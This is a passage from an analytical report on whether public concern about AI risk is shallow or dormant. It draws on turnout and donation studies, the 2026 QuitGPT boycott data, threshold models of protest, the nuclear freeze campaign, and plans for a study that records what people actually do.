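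Many people who said they would vote didn't and, more surprisingly, many who said they wouldn't did. In an earlier version of the study, 29% to 56% of predicted nonvoters voted. In the health studies that Sheeran combined, only about 7% of people who did not intend to act did so anyway. Voting may differ because it is a habit for many people and campaigns spend weeks reminding them to do it.

The two kinds of error can offset each other in the total. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people say they will vote and 300 say they won't. If 20% of the first group stay home and 45% of the second group vote, 695 people vote in all. The forecast of 700 is off by only 5, although 275 people predicted their own behavior wrongly.

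Rogers and Aida found that people's voting history predicted turnout better than their stated plans, whether the history came from official records or from memory. Actual voters were older, more partisan and more likely to be white than nonvoters, but people who predicted they would vote differed little from those who predicted they wouldn't. A pollster who relies on self-predictions could therefore misjudge what voters think about AI if opinion varies by age or party.

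The question "Would you vote against a candidate who opposed AI regulation?" is even harder to answer because people must predict both whether they will vote and what will decide their choice. Researchers can check only the first prediction against official records, which show who voted but not for whom.

After an election, some people claim to have voted when they didn't. In *Validation: What Big Data Reveal About Survey Misreporting and the Real Electorate* (2012), Stephen Ansolabehere and Eitan Hersh compared a large 2008 survey with voter records and found that nonvoters who claimed to have voted looked much like real voters, tending to be educated, partisan and interested in politics. People who see themselves as good citizens may feel more embarrassed about not voting.

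Researchers have argued about how much of the gap between reported and actual turnout comes from false reporting. Matthew Berent, Jon Krosnick and Arthur Lupia suggested in 2016 that some people who seemed to have lied had voted, but researchers had failed to find their records. People who agree to take surveys are also more likely than others to vote. In *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records* (2019), Ted Enamorado and Kosuke Imai used a more transparent method of matching names to records and concluded that false reporting was the main problem.

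Surveys that ask people whether they voted could show that people worried about AI vote at a higher rate, even if voting records showed no difference. Educated people who follow politics are likely to have read more about AI, and they are also the most likely to claim a vote they never cast. Exit polls largely avoid this problem by interviewing people as they leave a polling place, but pollsters still have to reach early voters in other ways.

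### What would show that AI changed votes

The best evidence would compare places that differ in exposure to a data center but are otherwise similar. Leah Stokes did this with wind farms in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016). Ontario's government had promoted wind power and overridden local objections, and Stokes compared voting near the turbines with voting elsewhere. The governing party lost 4% to 10% of its vote in the affected areas, and the effect extended about three kilometers from the turbines. Voters punished only the level of government responsible for the policy.

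A similar study of November 2026 could start with New Jersey's second district. Suppose the Democratic share rose from 44% to 51% in precincts near a proposed data center, and from 45% to 50% in precincts with similar incomes, ages and voting histories but no proposal. The data center would account for about 2 points of the 7-point rise. If those precincts cast 5% of the district's votes, the effect would add only a tenth of a point to the Democrats' share across the district. The comparison would miss voters farther away who blamed data centers for their electricity bills, so the study should also compare areas with different electricity prices. This method would work less well for concern about losing control of AI, because that risk isn't tied to particular places.

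Conjoint experiments, in which people choose between imaginary candidates, could fill this gap if researchers varied positions on AI safety and on local data centers separately. In some pairs, both candidates should oppose data centers, as many real candidates did. But the results would not show how many people noticed a candidate's position on AI in November.

To learn whether data centers changed votes, researchers would need to interview the same voters several times. If they ask only after the election, they can't tell whether people chose Brown because they opposed data centers or came to oppose them because Brown did. Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) and found that voters often adopt the positions of politicians they already support. The most informative group would be people who opposed data centers in January but still planned to vote Republican.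 Researchers could compare them with Republican voters who had the same views on prices and Trump but didn't object to data centers. If the opponents switched to the Democrats by November more often, the issue probably changed votes.

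## Reading donations and boycotts as evidence

A donation is better evidence than a vote that people will give something up because of their concern, since someone who gives $50 to a campaign has $50 less to spend on everything else. Canceling a chatbot subscription is harder to interpret, because a person who switches to a rival chatbot may lose very little.

### What people say they would give

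When pollsters ask people what they would donate, the answers tend to be too high. Economists measure this error, called hypothetical bias, by making the same offer to two similar groups and charging only one of them. In a study published in 2001, Patricia Champ and Richard Bishop let some Wisconsin electricity customers sign up to pay extra for wind power, and asked others whether they would sign up if they had the chance. More people accepted the hypothetical offer than the real one.

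Researchers usually express the bias as a ratio. If people say they would give $30 on average, and similar people give $10 when charged, the ratio is 3. The table compares a 2001 review by the economists John List and Craig Gallet with three later reviews: *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), Kanya et al. (2019), and *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*.

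| Review | Evidence | Stated amount divided by actual amount |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies | About 3 on average |
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 comparisons from 28 studies | 1.35 (median) |
| Kanya et al. | 159 comparisons from 50 papers | 3.2 (simple average), 1.79 (pooled estimate) |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | 462 observations from 87 studies | About 2 |

Much of the disagreement comes from a few studies in which people greatly overstated what they would pay. Suppose five studies find ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 10. Their median is 1.35, but the last study raises their average to 3.1. The reviews also chose their studies differently. Murphy and colleagues included only those that used the same method for the real and imaginary payments, because a difference in method could otherwise look like hypothetical bias.

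The bias also depends on what people are paying for. List and Gallet found that people overstate more for public goods, which benefit them whether or not they pay, than for private ones. Murphy and colleagues found only weak evidence of this difference. Safer AI would be a public good, so a cautious forecaster should use a ratio nearer 3 than 1.35 for donations to AI campaigns.

Pollsters can reduce the bias through survey design. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analyzed 131 studies and found that several techniques helped. Pollsters can warn people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, convince them that their answers may affect a real decision, or ask how certain they are of their answers. According to Loomis (2014), researchers can use certainty ratings to bring stated amounts down to the level of actual cash contributions.

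In the Wisconsin study, that meant counting only people who rated their certainty at 8 or more out of 10. In an earlier study by Champ and colleagues, about removing roads near the Grand Canyon, the cutoff had to be 10. A pollster asking about AI can't know the right cutoff without collecting some real payments.

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 worried adults about a group that campaigns for AI safety tests, and 200 of them say they would give it $50. That is $10,000 in stated donations. Dividing by 1.35 gives about $7,400, and dividing by 3 gives about $3,300. The lower figure more likely means that about 67 people would give the full $50 and the others nothing than that all 200 would give about $17 each.

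The group would raise even $3,300 only if it asked all 1,000 people, as the researchers did in most of these studies. At the same rate, it would raise about $330,000 in a city with 100,000 similar adults if it asked all of them, but less than $7,000 if it could reach only 2%.

### Giving away a bonus

Researchers can give respondents a bonus and let them donate part of it. This is a behavioral measure because it records what people do with real money. In a study of climate change, Peter Andre and colleagues asked thousands of American adults to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that offsets carbon emissions. On average, people gave away about half.

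Few Americans give $225 a year to climate charities, so the result can't be a forecast of ordinary donations. One reason for the difference is that the researchers carried out the choices of only a few randomly selected participants. If 1 participant in 300 receives the money, choosing to give away $225 costs 75 cents on average.

People also give more freely from money they have only just received. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren let participants share $10 with a stranger. When the researchers gave them the money, 19% kept all of it, compared with 79% when participants had earned it by answering test questions. Fredrik Carlsson, Haoran He and Peter Martinsson found a similar effect on gifts to charity in *Easy Come, Easy Go* (2013). A donation from savings is therefore stronger evidence of commitment than an equal donation from a bonus.

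Bonuses are more useful for comparing people. If respondents who are very concerned about losing control of AI give an AI safety group 40 cents of each dollar, and unconcerned respondents give 10 cents, concern is probably influencing their choices. If the figures are 40 and 35 cents, most of the giving comes from general generosity or a wish to look kind.

No published experiment seems to have offered the public this choice with a group that works on AI risk. Economists have instead estimated what reducing the risk should be worth. Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from a value of about $10 million per life, which comes from choices such as accepting a dangerous job for higher pay. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death would be worth $100,000 to each person. Nobody gives PauseAI that much out of an ordinary salary, but that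 doesn't prove people's concern is shallow. Donors would have to believe that their gift would noticeably reduce the risk, and few people have reason to believe that.

### Many small gifts and a few large ones

A group's total income is poor evidence of how many people care. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. Matching that would take 13.3 million gifts of $50. The institute's budget therefore shows mainly that one very rich person supported its work. Political groups' budgets also depend heavily on a few sources, AI companies and wealthy investors.

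Less is known about donations to the protest groups. PauseAI's organizers in Europe and the United States have both raised money on Manifund, a website that lists the individual gifts to each project. Anyone can count those donors, but the site covers only part of the movement's income. There seems to be no public breakdown of small and large gifts across all of PauseAI's branches, so outsiders can't tell how many people are paying for its protests.

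American charities' tax returns offer a partial check on whether donations come from many people or a few. Many charities have to report how much of their support over five years came from the part of each donor's gifts that exceeded 2% of the total. If a charity received $1 million over that period and one person gave $300,000 of it, $280,000 would count toward that figure. A high figure means that the charity relies on a few people.

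Without naming anyone, campaigns could publish the number of donors, the median gift and the share still giving a year later. The last number is especially useful for judging depth. Someone who gives $5 a month for two years has had about two dozen chances to stop, while someone who gives $120 once after an alarming headline may have forgotten the cause a week later.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

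The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026, after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political committee supporting Donald Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported more than 17,000 pledges from people who had canceled their subscriptions or said they would. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* gave a much higher count, also from the organizers.

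Interest in the boycott campaign surged at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to work with the Pentagon after a public standoff between the Pentagon and Anthropic. On March 2, *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported a claimed total of 1.5 million people. The claimed total soon rose to 2.5 million, and *Raving Against the Machine* later credited the campaign with more than four million cancellations.

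These totals mix very different acts. Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the 2.5 million covered not only people who had canceled but also those who had promised to give up the app or had posted online about boycotting it. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* points out that the campaign's own website called the number an estimate based on signatures, social media shares and app data.

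A commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that visitors to the boycott website could tick several boxes, only one of which said they had canceled, and that the counter seemed to include anyone who ticked any of them. The later claim of four million cancellations may well be a similar total, repeated without an explanation of what it counted. Even if all 2.5 million people on the counter had quit, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

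Independent data confirm that people reacted to the Pentagon deal. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a single day on February 28, and one-star reviews rose 775%. But the number of daily US users was only 2% lower than the previous week. Removing the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, so some people who deleted ChatGPT may have kept paying for it.

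Removals stayed high for at least two months. Bonifield (2026) reports that they were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. But ChatGPT also had more users to lose, with 78% more monthly users in April than a year earlier. If the two figures cover the same users, removals per user were about 30% higher in April than a year before. In March they were probably two to three times as high as a year before, so most of the surge had faded within weeks.

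Many people cancel AI subscriptions without any boycott. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a study of card payments which found that the four major providers kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year. If subscribers left at a steady rate, that would be a loss of 6% to 13% a month. To estimate the boycott's effect, a researcher would have to subtract these routine cancellations, along with those prompted by a better product. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that switching rose around major model releases.

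ChatGPT was also losing market share before the campaign began. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that its share of the US chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, or about 2 points a month. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts its share at 38.1% in April, about 7 points lower, which is a fall of about 2.4 points a month. At the earlier pace, ChatGPT would have lost about 6 of those 7 points anyway.

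The clearest change was in the popularity of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Apptopia found that Claude's share rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while the total number of Americans using chatbot apps each day was only 3.8% higher in April than in February. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* describes card data showing record numbers of paying Claude subscribers. Many people who left ChatGPT therefore seem to have moved to another AI company instead of giving up AI. OpenAI still had about five times as many paid accounts as Anthropic in March, according to Frommer's *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (2026).

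ChatGPT's total use showed no sign of the boycott by September. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that visits to ChatGPT's website and app were flat from July 2025 through June 2026, then rose to a record 61.35 billion in September. Some boycotters may have stayed away for good while new users more than replaced them. Tracking the card records of people who canceled in early March could settle this, but the study Lisa describes ends in April.

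Comparing market-share figures from different firms can give a false impression of recovery. Apptopia put ChatGPT's share at 38.1% in April, and Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) puts it at 46.4% at the end of May. The May figure comes from Sensor Tower, which reported it as a fall below 50% for the first time.

The boycott is weak evidence of fear of AI itself. Its main targets were political donations, immigration enforcement and military contracts, which belong under concern about misuse by people. Some users do cancel because they fear losing control of AI. *Cancelling GPT subscription*, for example, cites worry about advanced AI and a loss of trust in OpenAI to behave well. Card data can't distinguish that cancellation from one over Brockman's donation or a dull product.

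Canceling is also easy. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, the historian Rutger Bregman argued that it takes ten seconds and that the alternatives are just as good or better. Bregman sees this as the campaign's strength, since successful boycotts require little effort. But it makes cancellations weaker evidence of deep concern, because mildly annoyed customers can join as easily as committed ones. Most Americans had no subscription to cancel, since only 2.9% of consumers in the card study paid for a major AI service.

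### Using AI while worrying about it

Many people who worry about AI also use it. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, estimates that 115 million American adults use chatbots. In Quinnipiac's September poll, about 27% of adults, or 73 million people, did not report concern about AI and human survival. Even if all of them used chatbots, more than 40 million users would still be concerned.

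One can argue that people who say AI may threaten human survival, but won't give up chatbots, must have only a shallow concern. The Stanford researchers asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. The median in March 2026 was $11.40, though a minority who valued chatbots highly raised the average to $124.50. Someone who won't give up something worth $11 a month to them does not seem to be making even a small sacrifice for their concern.

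The opposing argument is that the sacrifice would achieve nothing, because AI companies would go on training more powerful systems whether or not one customer left. A person can therefore consistently use a chatbot and want the government to restrain its developer. The forum commenter who examined QuitGPT's counter wondered whether giving up the free version would hurt OpenAI, since it would save the company computing costs. Some people also have to use AI at work, and others may learn to use it because they fear losing their jobs to it.

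The opposing argument is more convincing for loss of control, where one person's use makes almost no difference. But the same argument could excuse nearly any inaction, including never donating, so it doesn't show that a user's concern is deep. Concern and behavior contradict each other more clearly when people's own choices contribute directly to the harm they fear. A parent who worries about companion chatbots but gives one to a ten-year-old is harder to defend than a parent who uses a chatbot to draft emails.

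Researchers could learn more by comparing worried and unworried people who use AI equally often. If the worried group would give up chatbots for much less money, their concern at least makes the product worth less to them. Some deeply concerned people would still ask for a lot of money. Dana's brother-in-law, the invented illustrator on the union committee, might pay for an image generator because clients now expect drafts the same day.

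## Allowing for concern that has not yet led to action

People can care a great deal about AI risk without protesting. Nearly all of the 73% of Americans who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about AI and human survival have stayed away from protests about it. Some may think that one more marcher would change nothing, just as a person may keep using a chatbot because one cancellation would change nothing. Some may be leaving the marching to others or waiting for a bigger crowd. Others may think that hardly anyone shares their worry, or may never have been invited.

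Mobilizable concern is dormant if it has not yet led to action. Dormant concern looks just like shallow concern until something changes, so we can't tell from a small crowd which of the two we are seeing.

### Leaving it to others

The economist Mancur Olson set out the first problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If protesters win safer AI, everyone benefits, including the people who stayed home. Each person therefore has a reason to let others do the work, which economists call free riding.

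Suppose a successful march would cut each American's chance of dying because of AI by one percentage point. At the value per life that Charles Jones uses, that benefit is worth $100,000 to each person. If one extra marcher raises the chance of success by one in 10 million, that marcher gives up a Saturday for an expected benefit of one cent. So someone can think the danger is enormous and still have no selfish reason to march.

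The calculation changes for people who care about others. An extra marcher brings the same one-cent benefit to each of about 270 million American adults, or $2.7 million in total, so an altruist who believed these numbers would have a strong reason to march every weekend.

People are tempted to leave the work to others in every public cause, so free riding can't explain why some causes draw large protests and others don't. But it does suggest that concern about data centers should lead to action more easily than equally deep concern about losing control of AI. About 430 people voted on the rules for large industrial projects in Harwood, North Dakota, so a family there could reasonably expect its effort to matter, while few families can expect their effort to affect a treaty on superintelligence.

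### Waiting for others

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) starts from the idea that people differ in how many others must act before they join in. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called this number a person's threshold. Once that many others have acted, the person begins to see the benefits of joining as greater than the drawbacks.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and there is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows by one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

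If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends with one rioter. The person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to riot first. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

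If a share *r* of the group has already joined, the share that will have joined at the next step is *F*(*r*), the share of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. Growth stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. A small change in how much thresholds vary can greatly change where growth stops. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25%, about 6% of the group joins when the standard deviation is 12.2 percentage points, and nearly everyone joins when it is 12.3.

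When an AI march draws only 50 people, observers can't tell how many others would have joined a march of 200. The pledge to march on Washington is an attempt to find these people before anyone has to travel.

Real crowds are probably less fragile than the one in the square. Granovetter's model assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced that rule with a probability of joining that rises as the crowd approaches a person's threshold. In one version of their model, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees a single rioter has a 45% chance of joining at the next step, compared with zero under Granovetter's rule. A little randomness made outcomes depend much less on one missing person. It could even start a riot in a group where everyone was waiting for one other person to act first.

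Each small AI protest gives people another chance to join on impulse. If organizers reach many more people every year and the crowds stay small, it becomes harder to believe that a large group of concerned people is still waiting to join.

### When a larger crowd keeps people home

In a simple threshold model, expecting more marchers can only make a person more willing to go. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this in Hong Kong, where supporters of democracy had marched every July 1 for years. The study followed 1,234 students at one university through the 2016 march.

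A week before the march, the students said whether they planned to go and guessed what share of the other students did. About 17% planned to go or thought it more likely than not that they would. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, which was higher than some had guessed and lower than others had. Two weeks after the march, all the students reported whether they had gone. The published percentages imply the following counts.

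| Students' first guess | Marched after hearing the true figure | Marched without hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Too high | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

Students who learned that more people would march were 2.1 percentage points less likely to go, while those who learned that fewer would march were 6.4 points more likely to go. Only 37 students marched, so these figures would have changed noticeably if a few students had decided differently, and the evidence for the 2.1-point drop is fairly weak on its own. Still, both differences count against the threshold model.

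The experiment also found a very large gap between intention and behavior. While 17% of the students had planned to march, only 3% did, fewer than one for every five who had planned to. In the Dutch missile protest, 40% of the people who wanted to march did. Turnout across Hong Kong was only 26,000, while the students had expected about 155,000 on average. A well-known bookseller who was due to lead the march withdrew that morning, fearing for his safety, which may have reduced turnout.

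Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons why a larger expected crowd might keep people at home. First, people may free ride, because each marcher is less necessary when more people march. Consistent with this, students who cared more about others were more likely to march, even among those with similar politics. Second, students thought the government was more likely to crack down on a larger protest. Third, joining a small protest may show friends more about a person's convictions than joining a huge one.

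Both accounts could be right, but for crowds of different sizes. The smallest July 1 march between 2003 and 2015 had drawn 17,000 people, so nobody in Hong Kong expected to march alone. An AI protest may draw only two dozen, and some people who would stay away from a protest that small might come if 500 others promised to. Cantoni and colleagues accept that the effect could reverse at another level of turnout. They also expect free riding to matter more in long-running movements under fairly tolerant governments, and threshold effects to dominate in a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail. AI protests in London and San Francisco take place under tolerant governments but are very small, so it is hard to say which effect is stronger there.

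The second row of the table matters most for judging depth. The researchers chose at random who heard the true figure, so the two groups should have been about equally committed to democracy. Yet 7.3% of one group marched, compared with 0.9% of the other. A belief about other people's plans was enough to produce that difference.

### Hidden and misjudged opinions

People may also keep their views to themselves. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misstating what you want because honesty would hurt you. If most citizens pretend to support a government, each of them thinks the others are loyal and stays quiet. A few open dissenters can then reveal how many others agree. Macy and Evtushenko note that researchers have used this idea to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union were so surprising.

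Preference falsification doesn't fit the general public's views on AI very well, since large majorities tell pollsters they are worried. It may fit people who work at AI companies. A manager might see a photograph of an engineer at a protest outside the office, though ten engineers who go together are harder to single out.

A more likely problem is that people are open about their own concern but underestimate everyone else's. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and the best evidence for it concerns climate change. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 69% said yes. When asked how many of their fellow citizens would say the same, people guessed 43% on average, and the average guess was too low in every country. *Americans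 experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports that people in the United States put the share of Americans who worry about climate change at 43%, when it was 66%.

People who guessed that more of the others were willing to contribute were also more likely to be willing themselves, by 0.46 percentage points for each extra point in their guess. If the guesses caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willingness could instead affect the guesses, because generous people may assume that others are like them.

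Hypothetical bias is another reason to doubt the 69%. If people overstated their willingness to give by a factor of 1.35 to 3, then 23% to 51% would actually give the money. The average guess of 43% falls within that range, so some respondents may have sensibly estimated what their neighbors would do if asked to pay.

*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of correcting people's guesses about public opinion. The 3,653 adults surveyed in 11 countries underestimated the share of their fellow citizens who held pro-climate views, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Telling people the true figure had almost no effect on their willingness to change their lifestyle or their support for government action, though it may have made them slightly more willing to voice an opinion. That would matter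 a little if, as the "spiral of silence" theory holds, people who think they are in a minority stay quiet and so make their view look rarer than it is.

Geiger and colleagues corrected people's beliefs about what others think, while the Gallup question was about what others would pay, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Even so, an AI campaign shouldn't expect much from a poster saying that 73% of Americans are concerned.

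It is unclear whether people underestimate how common concern about AI is. In the 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, respondents guessed that belief in a serious risk of extinction within ten years was twice as common as it was. People generally overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. Now that most Americans report concern about AI and human survival, the same tendency would lead them to underestimate how many others share it.

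### People nobody has asked

The simplest explanation for inaction is that nobody asked people to act. Hearing from the movement is one of the four steps to participation, and most people who worry about AI have probably not heard from it.

How people are invited matters, as well as whether they are invited. Cantoni and colleagues cite figures based on Alan Gerber and Donald Green's 2000 experiment on voter turnout. Mailings persuaded about 1% of people who would otherwise not have voted to do so, and home visits persuaded about 15.6%. Both rates would surely be lower for a march, but an organizer who has only sent emails knows little about how the same people would respond to a neighbor at the door.

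A request to attend one protest can also make later protests larger without deepening anyone's concern. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2020), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. Students who went because of it were more likely to protest again a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed.

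### How the nuclear freeze grew

Americans had feared nuclear war since 1945, but their protests against nuclear weapons rose and fell sharply. Meyer (1993), in *Peace Protest and Policy*, calls this a riddle, because US nuclear policy was relatively stable over the same four decades. The largest wave came in the early 1980s, with the campaign for a nuclear freeze.

In 1979, peace groups were already asking the United States to stop making and deploying new nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a disarmament researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes the campaign that followed. In November 1980, the proposed freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it. On June 12, nearly a million people marched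 in New York, though the International Disarmament Institute puts the number at 750,000 to 1 million. The campaign also collected more than 2.3 million signatures, and that fall voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum.

Polls in 1982 and 1983 found an average of about 72% in favor of a nuclear freeze and 20% against. A 1982 poll in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* put support for an "immediate" freeze at 57%, so the exact demand made some difference.

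A sudden rise in public concern can't easily explain the surge. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that ordinary people's beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little since 1945, and that support for a mutual freeze had also held steady. A pollster in 1978 would have had little reason to predict a million marchers four years later. However, support for higher military spending fell from 61% in 1981 to 16% in 1985, according to The Nation's *Remembering June 12*. Much of that fall may have come after the march, and the campaign may have partly caused it.

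Several other things changed at about the same time. The demand became simpler, and the Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race* describes it as one the average citizen could easily understand and opponents couldn't dismiss as pro-Soviet. The Reagan administration began a large nuclear buildup, and officials talked about winning a nuclear war. Churches, unions and professional associations joined the campaign and could contact their own members. Local votes gave people an easy way to take part before anyone asked them to travel to New York, and organizers timed the march to coincide with a United Nations session on disarmament. We can't tell from one case which of these mattered most.

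The July 2026 march in San Francisco asked each AI company to pause only if the others did. That demand resembled the nuclear freeze campaign's, but the crowd was tiny by comparison. AI campaigners do not yet have anything like the churches and unions that sustained the freeze campaign.

### The case against expecting a movement

The freeze is also a good example of how little most worried people do. Fiske sums up the public's response as "Most people do nothing." Even on the movement's biggest day, the million marchers were only about 0.4% of the US population, so nearly all of its supporters did not march.

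The people in Fiske's review had strong reasons to act, by their own account. Respondents in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at about one in three, and about 70% of respondents nationally rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most didn't write to a politician, join a group, give money or even sign a petition. They seldom thought about nuclear war, and there was no evidence that they expected their actions to have any effect. Fiske doesn't find this especially surprising, because most people do little in politics beyond voting, if they vote at all.

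Nuclear weapons still exist, but the freeze campaign had faded from view by the late 1980s. As Meyer observes in a later essay, the public attention an issue gets doesn't necessarily match its urgency. There is no reason to assume that a serious danger will eventually lead to a movement.

Small crowds are poor evidence of whether public concern about AI is shallow or dormant. Suppose most of the public shares each of 20 worries, and two of those worries will one day produce a mass movement. Before that happens, all 20 draw small crowds, so a small crowd doesn't change the one-in-ten chance that a given worry will produce a movement. Campaigners who point out that the nuclear freeze movement also began small are choosing their example after seeing how it ended.

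### Telling dormant from shallow concern

Anyone can explain away low turnout by saying that people's concern is dormant. The claim is useful only if dormant and shallow concern would lead to observably different behavior.

| What to watch | If concern is dormant | If concern is shallow |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's invitation to something nearby, on a free evening | Many people who ignored mass emails come | Most decline, or agree and stay home |
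| News about how many others plan to act | Turnout changes, in either direction | Turnout barely changes |
| A realistic chance of winning, such as a pending council vote | People who had done nothing start to act | The same few activists turn up |
| The months after alarming news | New members stay and take on work | Sign-ups stop and new members drift away |
| Churches, unions and clubs founded for other purposes | Members press them to take up the issue | Only specialist groups campaign on it |

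The second row comes from the Hong Kong experiment. The effect of hearing about others' plans was larger when the researchers left out students who had been certain they wouldn't march. People respond to news about a crowd if they were already considering joining it, and people with shallow concern usually aren't considering it.

No single sign is decisive. People may accept a friend's invitation because they want company more than safer AI, and a union may take up an issue because its leaders like it. Someone who is deeply worried may refuse every invitation because they believe protest is useless. The third row is the best check on that, because a realistic chance of winning removes that reason to refuse.

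Concern about data centers is the clearest example of this pattern. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, organized once a council decision gave them something specific to overturn. Anger about people misusing AI looks shallower, since most of the ChatGPT boycott's surge in app removals had faded within weeks. But deleting an app is a poor test of what those customers would do for a friend. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues ran suggest that many people worried about their jobs don't look to politics for help, so their inaction could reflect low expectations of politics more than weak concern.

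The evidence is mixed on whether people who worry about losing control of AI would act if given the chance. PauseAI's London crowds grew during 2026, as one would expect if some people had been waiting for an invitation. But most people who signed up with its British branch in September did not march, and nobody outside the group knows how many could easily have come.

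## Designing a study that separates shallow from mobilizable concern

Nobody knows how many of the people who signed up with PauseAI's British branch would march if a march were easy to reach. A researcher could answer that kind of question, about the whole public or one group's members, by asking a representative sample to take some action on AI and recording who does. No published study of concern about AI seems to have done all of this, but several have tried parts of it.

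### Studies that recorded what people did

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults online. Most chatted with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, and the rest chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling. To count as a signer, a person had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. None of the ten petitions was about AI in general, though one opposed facial recognition.

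The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, yet it added the fewest signatures of the eight approaches in the later experiment. With so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a modest link between the two effects. Still, message tests that measure only opinions, including the one by Trippenbach and colleagues, may not show which messages lead people to act.

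The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who already supported it. Many people evidently agreed with a cause and were ready to act once someone asked, at least when acting took a minute or two.

Studies of AI risk have mostly recorded easier acts or none. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI's economic effects and recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 experiment by the research group Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. Human extinction scored lowest for "willingness to act", at 14 out of 100. The post also compares the 300 people at PauseAI's February march with the 1,800 who signed a petition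 that stopped a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. Because signing is much easier than marching, this comparison can't show which cause has more committed supporters.

The funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk* would test several AI harms within a representative poll and record acts such as joining a campaign group. The two Hong Kong protest studies are still the best models for studying acts that take half a day, and the design below borrows from both.

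### Before the first interview

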